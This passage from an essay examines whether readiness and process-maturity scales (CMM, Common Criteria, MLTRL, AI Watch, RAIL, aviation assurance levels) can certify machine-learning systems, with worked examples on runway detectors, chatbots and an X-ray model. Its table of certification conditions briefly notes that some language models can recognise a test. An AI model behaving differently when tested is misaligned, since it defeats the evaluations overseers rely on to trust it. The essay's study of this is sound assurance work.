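Naik and colleagues then repeated the judging. When a new panel was given the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, the panel differed, and in most cases so did the selection of files. Only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The judges were consistent when given the same files, but the level depended heavily on which files they received. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may have made the same mistakes.

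The levels also depended heavily on the pass marks. Lowering the safety requirement from a rating of 2 to 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels, while none of 2,000 random variations of the weights, credits and other scoring settings changed more than one. Naik and colleagues chose the pass marks by their own judgement and have not yet compared them with any record of harm.

AgentStripes avoids one weakness of the CMM, because each level applies to a particular product and lapses when the developer releases a new version. But below three stripes it still grades the safeguards in the design, and an agent with all of them could perform its tasks poorly. Naik and colleagues say that a level is not a certification, and that nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes fail less often.

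### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, separates the claim from the checking more fully. The developer first states which security functions the product has. A licensed laboratory then examines that claim at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, with higher levels requiring a more rigorous examination. Unlike aviation's assurance levels, these do not follow automatically from how much harm a failure would do.

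A product that passes at EAL7 on a short list of functions may offer less protection than one that passes at EAL2 on a long list, so a buyer has to read the list as well as the level.

### One process, several behaviours

Process scales assume that a developer who repeats a good process will get similar products. This is reasonable for conventional software, because building the same source code in the same way gives the same program. But training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

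Suppose two runway detectors come out of the same training procedure. One relies on the painted markings, and the other on the mown grass beside the runway, which appears in nearly all the training pictures. They disagree only about runways without grass, which make up a share $p$ of all pictures in the data. The probability that a random test set of $n$ pictures contains no such runway is

$$(1-p)^n$$

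If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the test set has 1,000 pictures, this comes to about 0.90, so the two detectors will get exactly the same test score nine times out of ten, even though the second may miss every runway in a desert.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The same training procedure can produce several models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The resulting models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar effects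 in medical imaging and language processing.

An appraiser who visited the maker of the two runway detectors would find the same data records, training program and reviews behind both, and would have no reason to rate the process differently for either. Fixing the random seed would make the process repeatable, but it might then reliably produce the detector that looks for grass. Telling the detectors apart requires testing both on runways without grass. A mature developer is more likely to think of that test and keep the results, but would have to run it again after retraining, because the new model could have picked up the other habit.

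## The argument that a maturity level cannot certify learned behaviour

Readiness levels leave out failure rates, and process levels can be identical for two models that behave differently. A better scale might fix either problem. But there is also a general argument that no maturity level, on any scale, is enough to certify a system with learned behaviour:

1. A certificate predicts that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions.
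2. A maturity level reports what people did and observed before the assessment.
3. Moving from that report to that prediction requires four things: the same system, the same conditions, a sound way to infer untested cases from tested ones, and behaviour that does not depend on being tested.
4. In systems with learned behaviour, at least one of the four usually fails, or nobody can check it.
5. So a maturity level alone does not justify a certificate.

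The fourth premise is a factual claim that only evidence from tests and use can settle. The other premises depend on what certificates and levels mean and on how prediction works.

### Certificates describe the past too

The official definitions seem to contradict the first premise. The entry for *attestation* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, a former association of accreditation bodies, describes certification as attestation by a third party. If a certificate only reports a past demonstration, it concerns only the past, just as a level does.

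A maturity level rests on a past demonstration, but requirements usually concern how a system will operate in the future. An airline, for example, buys a certified aircraft for the flights it will make. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says developers must consider the operating conditions a system will meet throughout its life.

The prediction can be uncertain. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes a licence as reflecting enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt. Regulators can also choose how much uncertainty to accept. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency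 asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Approval would then still involve a prediction, though a weaker one.

### Levels can forecast

A defender of maturity scales could reply that a level is evidence about future behaviour as well as a record of past work. In the inventory system that Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter studied, higher process levels were associated with a smaller share of severe defects. And all evidence about the future comes from the past, including the test results behind every certificate.

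Both points are correct, but that study supports a forecast about the average defect, whereas a certifier has to decide about one product in one use. The level also leaves out the details in the test reports behind it. If an assessor reads those reports and makes a sound prediction from them, the reports have justified the certificate and the level has added little.

### What a prediction needs

Suppose a runway detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 pictures. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, if the four conditions hold.

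- **The same system.** The figure applies to the version that took the test.
- **The same conditions.** If 2% of the pictures in use come from conditions that the test left out, the detector might fail on all of them. The bound then rises to $0.98 \times 0.3\% + 2\% \approx 2.3\%$, more than seven times as high.
- **A sound inference.** Even within the tested conditions, the tester needs a reason to extend the result to other pictures. Random sampling provides one. If she had picked the 1,000 clearest pictures, the calculation would be worthless.
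- **No dependence on testing.** The detector must treat a picture in the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

These requirements may look too strict, since hardware and ordinary software can violate all of them. Valves wear out, and no two castings are identical. Ariane 5's software failed on a value that its engineers had not tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If no product meets the requirements, they can't be a problem specific to machine learning.

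A maturity level alone would certify neither a learned system nor a valve, and NASA's heritage rule already removes the top level from proven equipment in a new setting. Learned systems differ in what other evidence an assessor can use. For a valve, she has the physics of metal and records of wear. For ordinary software, she can read the code and trace each part to a requirement. A reviewer who had Ariane 5's trajectory could have found the conversion that would overflow. The FAA says that learning breaks the link between requirements and implementation, because a designer cannot derive a network's thousands of weights from the requirements or trace them back.

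### A valve, an image classifier and a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a valve, a frozen image classifier and a customer-service chatbot have all reached level 9. The chatbot's owner has just given it a new system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

| Condition | Valve | Frozen image classifier | Chatbot with a new system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system | Nearly, within manufacturing tolerances and known wear | Yes, if the model and the equipment around it match the tested version | No, because the instructions differ |
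| Same conditions | Engineers can measure pressure, temperature and fluid | Partly, since pictures differ in ways that nobody lists | Hard to check, since users can type anything |
| Sound inference | Physics connects one pressure to another | Random sampling supports an average failure rate | Weak, since nobody has a fair sample of future conversations |
| No dependence on testing | Normally holds | Usually holds, since the answer depends on the picture | Uncertain, since some language models can recognise a test |

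A valve body that withstands 150 bar will also withstand 100, because the stress in the metal rises with the pressure. A few well-chosen tests can therefore cover a whole range. The inference would not hold for a corrosive new fluid, but an engineer would know to ask about the fluid.

No comparable rule connects a classifier's result on one picture to its result on the next. A classifier that is right about pictures taken at noon and at dusk may still be wrong about one taken at four o'clock. Random sampling can show that such failures are rare on average, but not where they occur. That may be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but for landing aircraft a certifier would also want to know whether the failures cluster at one airport.

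The chatbot's case is the hardest. Suppose a bank first tells it to answer questions about accounts, and later tells it to solve every problem without passing the customer to staff. Its parameters are the same, but no earlier test included the new instruction. Some of the old results probably still apply, such as those on its knowledge of the bank's fees, but others may not, such as those on how often it admits that it cannot help. The bank would have to test again to find out which.

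Even with a fixed prompt, testers can't try every input. In its paper, the FDA acknowledges that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The same question can also get different answers on different occasions.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

Changes to a learned system are hard to contain. Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google. A model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how the model uses the rest.

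Take a simple model that estimates an aircraft's height by combining a camera reading $c$ with a radar reading $r$. Both have independent errors of typically 2 metres, so training gives them about equal weight. The company then fits a better camera, with a typical error of 1 metre, and retrains the model:

$$\hat h = 0.5\,c + 0.5\,r \quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat h = 0.8\,c + 0.2\,r$$

The typical error of the estimate falls from about 1.4 metres to 0.9, but the radar now has less than half its former influence, even though the radar itself is unchanged. If a fault makes the camera read 10 metres too high, the old model is wrong by 5 metres and the new one by 8. The new model is better on average but worse during this fault, so the old test of a camera fault no longer applies.

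Freezing the model does not prevent every such effect. If the original camera always read 10 metres too low, training would have compensated by adding 5 metres to the estimate. If a technician later corrects the camera without retraining the model, every estimate becomes 5 metres too high. Sculley and colleagues warn about this kind of silent correction. They also describe a model that reads both old and new product numbers. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model loses information it was still using for some products.

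Sculley and colleagues say that changing one input to a model may change the weights of the others. Their name for this principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is an exaggeration, and many changes do little harm. The principle matters to a certifier because she cannot assume that a local change has only local effects, as she often can when a mechanic replaces a valve. They suggest keeping frozen copies of inputs that come from other systems, and comparing a model's predictions across separate slices of the data. A frozen copy can go out of date, however, so the developer eventually has to update it and test again.

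### Freezing the model and narrowing its use

Developers can do a lot to meet the four conditions. They can freeze the model, and the FAA expects each new version to go through safety assurance again. The agency treats systems that keep learning in service as a research problem, because nobody can qualify every version. Tate and colleagues suggest that testing such systems may never end.

Narrow operating conditions also help. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that has trouble avoiding obstacles in high winds. An authority could first license it for light winds over flat terrain, then for stronger winds or for terrain with obstacles, and later for both. Each step would need evidence from the conditions it adds.

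If random sampling is also used, a frozen image classifier in a narrow role might satisfy all four conditions, which is why the fourth premise says "usually". But the example of the corrected camera shows that the system around a frozen model can change, and a list of conditions covers only the differences its writers thought of. Measurements of real systems are needed to find out how often such differences matter. If tests generally predicted performance in use, the argument would be much weaker.

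### One gate among several

Regulators rarely propose to certify anything on a maturity level alone, so the conclusion may seem to attack a position that nobody holds. A level could instead be one gate in a "gated" programme, in which a candidate must pass one approval after another. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) describes such programmes and notes that authorities already license drivers, pilots and ship operators this way.

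Under this argument, a maturity level can still inform certification. A low level can be a good reason to refuse a certificate, because an authority has little to approve if the product is still a laboratory model. A high level can show that a detailed review is worth the expense. In the scheme that Tate and colleagues propose, a developer makes an explicit claim, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might claim that a drone will not hit obstacles, which depends on the drone detecting buildings in flight. The records used to assign a maturity level could support that claim if they include flights near buildings.

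Passing a second gate adds less assurance when it relies on the same evidence as the first. For example, a product might receive its readiness level and pass its safety test on the basis of the same eighteen flights.

### Licensing machines like pilots and doctors

A more serious challenge to the argument is that authorities already license people, such as pilots and doctors, whose behaviour is learned. They do this through exams, supervised practice and repeat checks, even though no examiner can inspect a candidate's brain or test every emergency.

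Several groups have proposed something similar for machines. *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) argues for a driving test. Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, has since built one with about 50 tests. It reported in The Hill that the test had exposed deficiencies in commercial systems, which then needed software changes. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar exams may build more trust than technical checklists, although public trust is not the same as safety.

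*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing medical AI much as authorities license clinicians. A summary from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the parallels: board exams, a supervised "residency" at accredited centres, a defined scope of practice, yearly retests, and boards that can suspend a licence. Alon Bergman, who developed a related proposal with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, gave Penn LDI the example of an AI for a rural clinic. It would have to score at least the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then see patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe on its own, and would expire after a year or two.

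The FDA's discussion paper, which the agency stresses is neither guidance nor policy, also draws on how clinicians qualify. One yardstick it considers is the performance of a median clinician. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper does not explain how manufacturers should set the requirements that would determine the pass marks.

The comparison holds in an important respect, because an authority can reasonably approve something it cannot fully explain or exhaustively test. Henry Liu, who argues for a driver's test for self-driving cars, acknowledged in Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent every crash. Human driving tests don't prevent every crash either. But these schemes rely on exams, trials and limits on use. A hospital, for example, requires more than a certain grade before it lets a doctor operate. The success of such schemes would therefore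 not show that a maturity level is enough.

Human exams also leave out what examiners can take for granted. Sivak and Schoettle point out that American driving tests do not check whether a candidate can recognise patterns, presumably because all people are good at it. They suggest that a fallen power line or a flooded road might confuse a computer. Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric*, notes that even a brilliant 12-year-old driver cannot get a licence, because being 16 stands in for judgement that the road test does not measure. That judgement is central to qualifying military pilots, and an autonomous aircraft has no pilot whose judgement an officer can trust. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, explains that US naval officials clear an aircraft on engineering evidence, while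 a commanding officer qualifies a pilot largely by trusting her decisions when something goes wrong.

Exam scores are harder to interpret for a model than for a person because a model makes unfamiliar errors. A person who passes a difficult medical exam can almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped answering, but we can't assume the same of a model that passes. The FAA advises developers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", partly because its malfunctions are notably different from a person's.

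Supervised hours also work differently for a student driver and a self-driving car. A student who drives by day gains skills that help at night, but Sivak and Schoettle argue that daytime miles do not help a car drive at night if it lacks suitable sensors. A frozen model does not improve during a trial. The hours can still provide evidence about its performance, and they could support a restricted licence that excludes driving at night or in snow.

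Copying also changes the risk, because copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose one driver in a hundred has a dangerous weakness that the exam misses. Among 10,000 new drivers, about 100 will have it. If a car model has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of such a weakness, a fleet of 10,000 copies will contain either none or 10,000. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but the whole fleet could fail on the same foggy morning. Ariane 5's backup unit didn't help because it was a copy of the main unit and had the same fault. Copies also have advantages, since testing one provides evidence about all of them and a single correction can repair the whole fleet.

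That correction can also introduce a new fault overnight. Yearly checks suit doctors, whose skills usually change slowly, but a developer could replace a model several times between checks. A licensing scheme for machines would need to require retests after updates as well as at fixed dates.

Koopman would keep the road test but add evidence of good engineering, which he treats as the machine's equivalent of being 16. Process scales could therefore play a part in licensing, but they are weaker evidence about a machine than age is about a person. Sixteen-year-olds all have human brains and years of ordinary life behind them, whereas the same disciplined process can produce one runway detector that relies on painted markings and another that relies on grass.

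## Readiness scales rewritten for machine learning

NASA's readiness levels don't cover training data, retraining or monitoring, so several groups have rewritten them for machine learning. The new scales mostly follow NASA's in moving a system up a level when someone has tested a more complete version of it in a more realistic setting. They differ more in what moves a system down a level and in what the developer has to do after release.

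### Levels with a way back down

Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, sketched an early version and illustrated it with software that adjusts solar panels through the day. A larger group from universities, technology companies and NASA then expanded the sketch into Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, or MLTRL. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, define ten levels:

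| Level | Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A sound idea and a research plan |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Research claims that hold up in a simulated setting |
| 3 | System development | Cleaner, tested code that other people can use |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Useful results on real, representative data |
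| 5 | Capability | A module for a larger product, with draft product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, checked against changes in the data |
| 7 | Integration | Tests of critical scenarios inside the existing system |
| 8 | Flight-ready | The final form, checked against every requirement |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitoring, regular reviews and a process for updates |

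Each level ends in a review, where the reviewers either "graduate" the technology or list what it still lacks. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product, although it does not have to include an outside authority. A system made of several parts takes the level of its lowest-rated part, as on NASA's scale.

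Reviewers work from a record called a TRL Card, which lists the versions of the code, model and data, the assumptions behind them, known weaknesses and the intended use. The team also scores each requirement's risk by multiplying its probability of failure by an importance value from 1 to 10. These scores help set priorities but can hide severity. A requirement of importance 8 with a 5% chance of failure scores 0.4, the same as one of importance 1 with a 40% chance.

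Lavin and Renard had already argued against moving straight up the levels, and MLTRL provides for returns to lower levels, called switchbacks. Some happen when engineers find a gap while combining parts, or when a review panel sends a component back, sometimes for business reasons. Others are built into the scale, such as a path from level 9 to level 4 for lessons from the field. A switchback involves more than retraining the component on extra data, because the component has to pass the reviews again on its way up.

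The most important of these rules for a certifier is that any change to a component of the released version sends it back to level 7 or lower. A retrained model must therefore pass the integration tests and the final release decision again, even if the developer considers the change an improvement.

At level 9 the developer must watch for two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. The developer also has to store the model's outputs, because the right answers often arrive late. Location matters too. In a project that uses night-sky cameras to look for meteors, fireflies and other insects appeared as false meteors at the stations in Australia and New Zealand. The team sends low-confidence detections to scientists for checking.

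### Brain tissue and metal surfaces

Lavin and colleagues follow one project from pure mathematics to two products. At levels 0 and 1, researchers found that a certain kind of curved space arranges unlabelled data by its hidden hierarchy. At level 2, they tested the method on synthetic images with known features, and it could pick out unusual images and show how they differed from the rest.

By level 5 the project had two applications. One looked for cancerous tissue in microscope slides from brain surgery, and the other for defects in metal surfaces. In both, the software assisted a human expert.

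Reviews at levels 3 to 5 added requirements the original research had not covered, such as confidence scores and results an expert could interpret. They also raised the possibility of a feedback loop. If pathologists mainly gave the software the slides they found difficult, its inputs would gradually become less like its training data.

The card for the tissue version, then at level 4, reports accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also contains three warnings:

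- The training images and the images in use must come from exactly the same sensors.
- A change of imaging source requires the team to retrain the full model.
- Nobody has validated the model for other diseases.

These lines would help a certifier more than the level, because they amount to a first draft of the operating conditions. They also describe a change that would invalidate the accuracy figure.

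The metal inspection software later reached level 9. When it moved from one site to another, the balance between false alarms and missed defects shifted significantly, so the team added a check of that balance to its automated release process. A pharmaceutical partner took over the tissue software and integrated it into its own systems.

The case shows that reviews can reveal problems before release, and that a difference between sites can still appear afterwards. But Lavin and colleagues describe their own projects without comparing them with similar projects that used another method, and they give no failure rates from use. They call the approach "proven", but their examples better support their comparison of it to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot".

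### Ready for how broad a task?

The European Commission's *AI Watch* charts keep the nine standard readiness levels but add a second axis, generality, for how broad a task is. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), who developed the charts, argue that a readiness level for machine translation, for instance, means nothing until someone specifies that breadth. Generality includes both the range of situations a technology can handle and how well it copes with poor conditions such as noise.

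A robot that vacuums floors is at level 9. A robot that also lifts objects, cleans beneath them and puts them back, with people and pets around, would be at a much lower level. The charts show the same pattern for virtual assistants:

| Breadth of the assistant's task | Readiness in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Set written questions in one subject | 9 |
| Spoken questions across many subjects | 7 to 9 |
| Open-ended conversation, with a model of the user's needs | 1 to 3 |

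The bottom row is badly out of date, because the report appeared before ChatGPT and conversational assistants have since become everyday products. A chart for a fast-moving technology therefore needs a date as well as a stated breadth.

A technology moves up a level on these charts when the best research team or company in the world reaches that level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chose the best performer over the average because others can copy digital technology quickly. This makes sense for a policymaker who wants to know what is possible, but a certifier has to judge a particular product, which may be much worse than the best one.

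A level can fall if widespread use reveals flaws or safety problems. The charts do not set out a monitoring programme to find them, because they grade a whole technology, for which no single developer is responsible.

Stating the breadth of a task creates a temptation similar to the one created by stating operating conditions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that funding programmes that demand a high readiness level encourage researchers to pick one convenient domain and tune the system to it. They also worry about average scores, because a face recognition system might get 70% on a benchmark (a standard test) and make most of its errors on noisy pictures. They suggest a much higher pass mark, such as 99%. That would help, but if noisy pictures made up 1% of the benchmark, a system could fail on all of them and still pass.

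### Gates for data, people and oversight

A broader definition of readiness comes from two American defence specialists, a test pilot and a scholar of AI and national security. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a military system could reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five gates:

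- **Alignment.** The system's behaviour stays within its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement. Testers look for violations by deliberately trying to provoke them.
- **Justified confidence.** Tests across many conditions, possibly thousands of simulated missions, show an error rate that is acceptable for the task.
- **Governance.** Named people are responsible for the system, records show which version is in use, and operators can shut it down.
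- **Data readiness.** The training and test data represent the mission. A drone trained only on summer pictures would score low for winter.
- **Human readiness.** Operators have trained with the system and know when to doubt it.

A system has to meet a minimum standard at every gate, so excellent data cannot compensate for untrained operators. But Browne and Bailey set few firm standards. They say a system that makes things up in 10% of trials would not be ready, but that the acceptable rate depends on the mission. They ask what counts as "aligned enough" and admit the answer is partly a value judgement. They would also let commanders field a system with a known shortfall if the need were urgent.

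Browne and Bailey write that retraining or drift can make a ready system "un-ready". The governance gate therefore includes plans to log performance after release, and a new kind of failure leads to a reassessment. They would prefer an independent team to do the assessments, because developers tend to be optimistic. They also suggest that each AI component come with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a stated use.

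Their paper contains no case studies, but an earlier one does. Browne, Pike and Bailey introduced an AI Readiness Level for national security in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), Browne, Pike and Bailey's case studies show that commercially mature systems at TRL 9 can score as low as 1 on the new scale once assessors consider risks specific to AI.

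Such a gap shows that the two scales measure different things, but not that the low-scoring systems went on to fail. A certifier would need evidence of those failures before trusting the new score over the old one.

### The lowest of several caps

Vasquez and colleagues combine MLTRL, AI Watch's approach and an older set of AI readiness dimensions into a Unified AI Readiness Level. They designed it so that an assessor or a language model can assign a level from a written description alone.

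The assessor first finds the most realistic setting in which the system has worked. Laboratory tests of the combined parts give level 4, tests on real and representative data give level 5, and a pilot in the actual setting gives level 7. Plans do not count, and neither does the reputation of a ready-made component, because its maturity does not carry over to a new product.

Next come the caps. Write $\ell$ for the level from the first step and $c_1$ to $c_6$ for caps on six aspects of the project: its specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the learning method. Each cap is 9 if the description reveals no problem, and 6 or 4 if it does, depending on severity. A further cap $\rho$ is 7 for a product in a regulated field that has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. The recommended level is

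$$L = \min(\ell, c_1, \ldots, c_6, \rho)$$

A medical product with excellent trial results but unresolved questions about its right to use patients' data would therefore get a 4.

Because of $\rho$, a regulated product cannot reach level 8 until an authority has certified it. As with NASA's level 8, the level depends on the approval, so it cannot be used as evidence for granting it.

Level 9 requires sustained operation, monitoring for drift and falling performance, and a process for retraining or feedback. A product launched without monitoring stays at level 8. When a developer reworks part of a released system, the assessor grades that part on its current state.

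RAIL, the program that applies these rules, uses one language model in several roles. One instance assesses the setting, six others each check for a single kind of gap, and ordinary code takes the minimum. A final "chief expert" can lower the result but not raise it. Any instance that imposes a cap must quote the passage that justifies it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the approach on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre. They also had the same model grade the theses in a single pass under three sets of rules.

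| Rules and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRLs, single pass | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| AI Watch's version of the TRLs, single pass | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified scale, single pass | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale, RAIL | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

Under the AI Watch rules, the model put six of the ten theses at level 7, which is a prototype in its operational setting. One of the six, which had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, got a 5 under RAIL. A thesis on tomato detection also dropped from 5 to 4 under RAIL, because one instance found a sentence, missed by the single pass, saying that some classes were much more common than others in the real validation data.

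Vasquez and colleagues had no expert grades to compare with, so the test cannot show which levels were right. They argue that student projects rarely get close to deployment, which makes the lower grades more plausible. With the same model and theses, the choice of rules and method still moved the average by 1.7 levels. A buyer who hears that a product is at "level 6" needs to ask which scale the seller used and how they applied it.

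A more serious problem for certification is that the scale treats missing facts as neutral. Its six caps apply only when the description mentions a gap. This protects a thesis writer who had no reason to discuss data law, but a company could get a higher level by leaving out an awkward fact than by disclosing it. The scale is stricter about monitoring and certification, where the developer has to provide evidence. An authority would need to apply that stricter rule throughout.

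### Trust in spacecraft and a use-case scale

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gives an autonomous spacecraft one score for readiness and another for how far people trust it. High trust with low readiness is a sign of over-confidence. The top readiness level requires continuous monitoring for anomalies and successful operation in more than one programme, whereas NASA's Mars camera reached level 9 after a single landing.

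The second, by Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer, is an eleven-level scale centred on the use case. As Vasquez and colleagues describe it, a team must define the problem in its own field, audit the data and check compliance before it starts building. This is meant to prevent projects in which the technology is mature but the product fails in use.

### Agreement between assessors and later failures

| Scale | What gets the level | Evidence | Treatment of change | Agreement between assessors | Check against later failures |
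|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLTRL, by Lavin and colleagues | A model, a component or a whole system | Tests, requirements and a card, reviewed at each level | A changed component returns to level 7 or lower | Not reported | None reported |
| AI Watch charts, by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | A technology at a stated breadth | Literature, products and expert opinion | Experts reconsider the level if use reveals flaws | Error bars show doubt and disagreement | None reported |
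| Five gates, by Browne and Bailey | A military AI system with its operators | Tests, data checks, oversight plans and training records | New failures lead to reassessment | Not reported; they admit some subjectivity | None reported |
| Unified scale and RAIL, by Vasquez and colleagues | A project, as described in writing | Demonstrated results and admitted gaps | The reworked part gets a new grade | No comparison with experts | None reported |

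There is little evidence on how closely assessors agree. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues asked specialists to review their initial grades, and suggest that a larger group with more training would give more reliable error bars. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier language-model assistant that estimated ordinary TRLs for eight prototypes. It matched the experts on four, came within one level on three, and missed the last by at least two. An error of one level hardly matters in a survey of a research field, but it could change the decision if level 7 were the pass mark for release.

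None of the four proposals reports a study that followed graded systems into use and counted their failures. Process scales have some evidence of this kind, since Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter linked a developer's level to the severity of defects that users found. A similar study of machine learning products would need a recorded level for every release, a count of failures relative to use, and some released products at low levels for comparison. Developers who follow these scales try not to release such products, so the study might have to use companies that ignored the scales or released early.

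A higher level on any of these scales is a reasonable sign of more careful work, but nobody can convert it into an expected failure rate until someone does such a study.

### An X-ray model changes hospitals

The differences between the scales become clearer when a proven product moves to a new site. Suppose a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays has worked well for two years at hospital A, where every scanner comes from the same manufacturer. The developer monitors it, and a regulator has approved it. Hospital B, whose scanners come from another manufacturer and produce images with different contrast, then installs an identical copy. Nobody has tested the model on images from these scanners.

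At hospital A, the model is at level 9 on both MLTRL and the unified scale. On an AI Watch chart, reading X-rays from that one make of scanner is also at level 9.

MLTRL's rule about updates covers changes to components of the released version, but the model's file is the same, so the reviewers would have to decide whether a scanner counts as a component. If the model's card requires the same sensors, as the card for the brain tissue software does, the reviewers can see that hospital B breaks an assumption. They would send the model back to level 7 or lower, perhaps to level 4, where the team has to show results on real data that represent the new hospital. Without that line on the card, the model might stay at level 9 and read patients' X-rays until monitoring picked up the change in contrast.

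AI Watch usefully requires the assessor to state the range of scanners before giving a level. But the level for "any common scanner" depends on the best system in the world. If a competitor's model already works with many makes of scanner, the technology is at level 9 for the broad task too. Hospital B would learn that a suitable product exists, but not whether the one it bought is suitable.

**The unified scale.** Here the result depends on what the developer writes. Suppose the description mentions two years of monitored use and the regulator's approval, but not the scanners. Nothing triggers a cap:

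$$\min(9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 9$$

Now suppose the developer adds that all the data came from one make of scanner and that the model may not work on others. The instance that checks data quality could treat this as a severe gap and set its cap to 4:

$$\min(9, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 4$$

One truthful sentence has lowered the model's rating by five levels. The first step might also give a lower level, because the rating of a broad claim depends on the evidence for the whole claim. The approval is recorded only as yes or no, so an approval limited to hospital A's scanners counts as much as one that includes hospital B's.

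| Scale | Level for use at hospital B | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| MLTRL | 7 or lower, or still 9 | A line about scanners on the card, or monitoring after installation |
| AI Watch | Whatever the best system has reached on that range of scanners | The assessor's statement of the range |
| Unified scale | 4 or 9 | A sentence in the developer's description |

An assessor using Browne and Bailey's data gate would ask directly whether the data represent the new hospital. But someone would first have to decide that moving the system there called for a new assessment, and the trigger Browne and Bailey name is a new kind of failure in use.

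NASA's older heritage rule is more reliable in this case because reuse itself triggers it. The model would drop to level 5 on arrival at hospital B, since the environment and the equipment around the model have both changed.

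## How aviation approves conventional software

NASA's heritage rule can trigger a new assessment, but it doesn't specify how much evidence the assessors need. Aviation authorities base that amount on the harm a failure could cause. Their rules for conventional software assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code, and machine learning undermines that assumption.

### From the worst effect to a level

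Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Before anyone writes the software that controls them, engineers ask what would happen if the spoilers stayed down or rose at the wrong moment. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that unintended actions are often more serious than the loss of a function. Spoilers that rose just before landing could cause a crash, so the worst effect is catastrophic.

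The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five classes of effect and gives a target for how often each may occur, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will fly. Each class has a matching design assurance level, from A to E. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software that the American standards body RTCA issued in 2012. The numbers of objectives come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry.

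| Class | Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | $10^{-7}$ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or extra work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | $10^{-3}$ or less | D | 26 |
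| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

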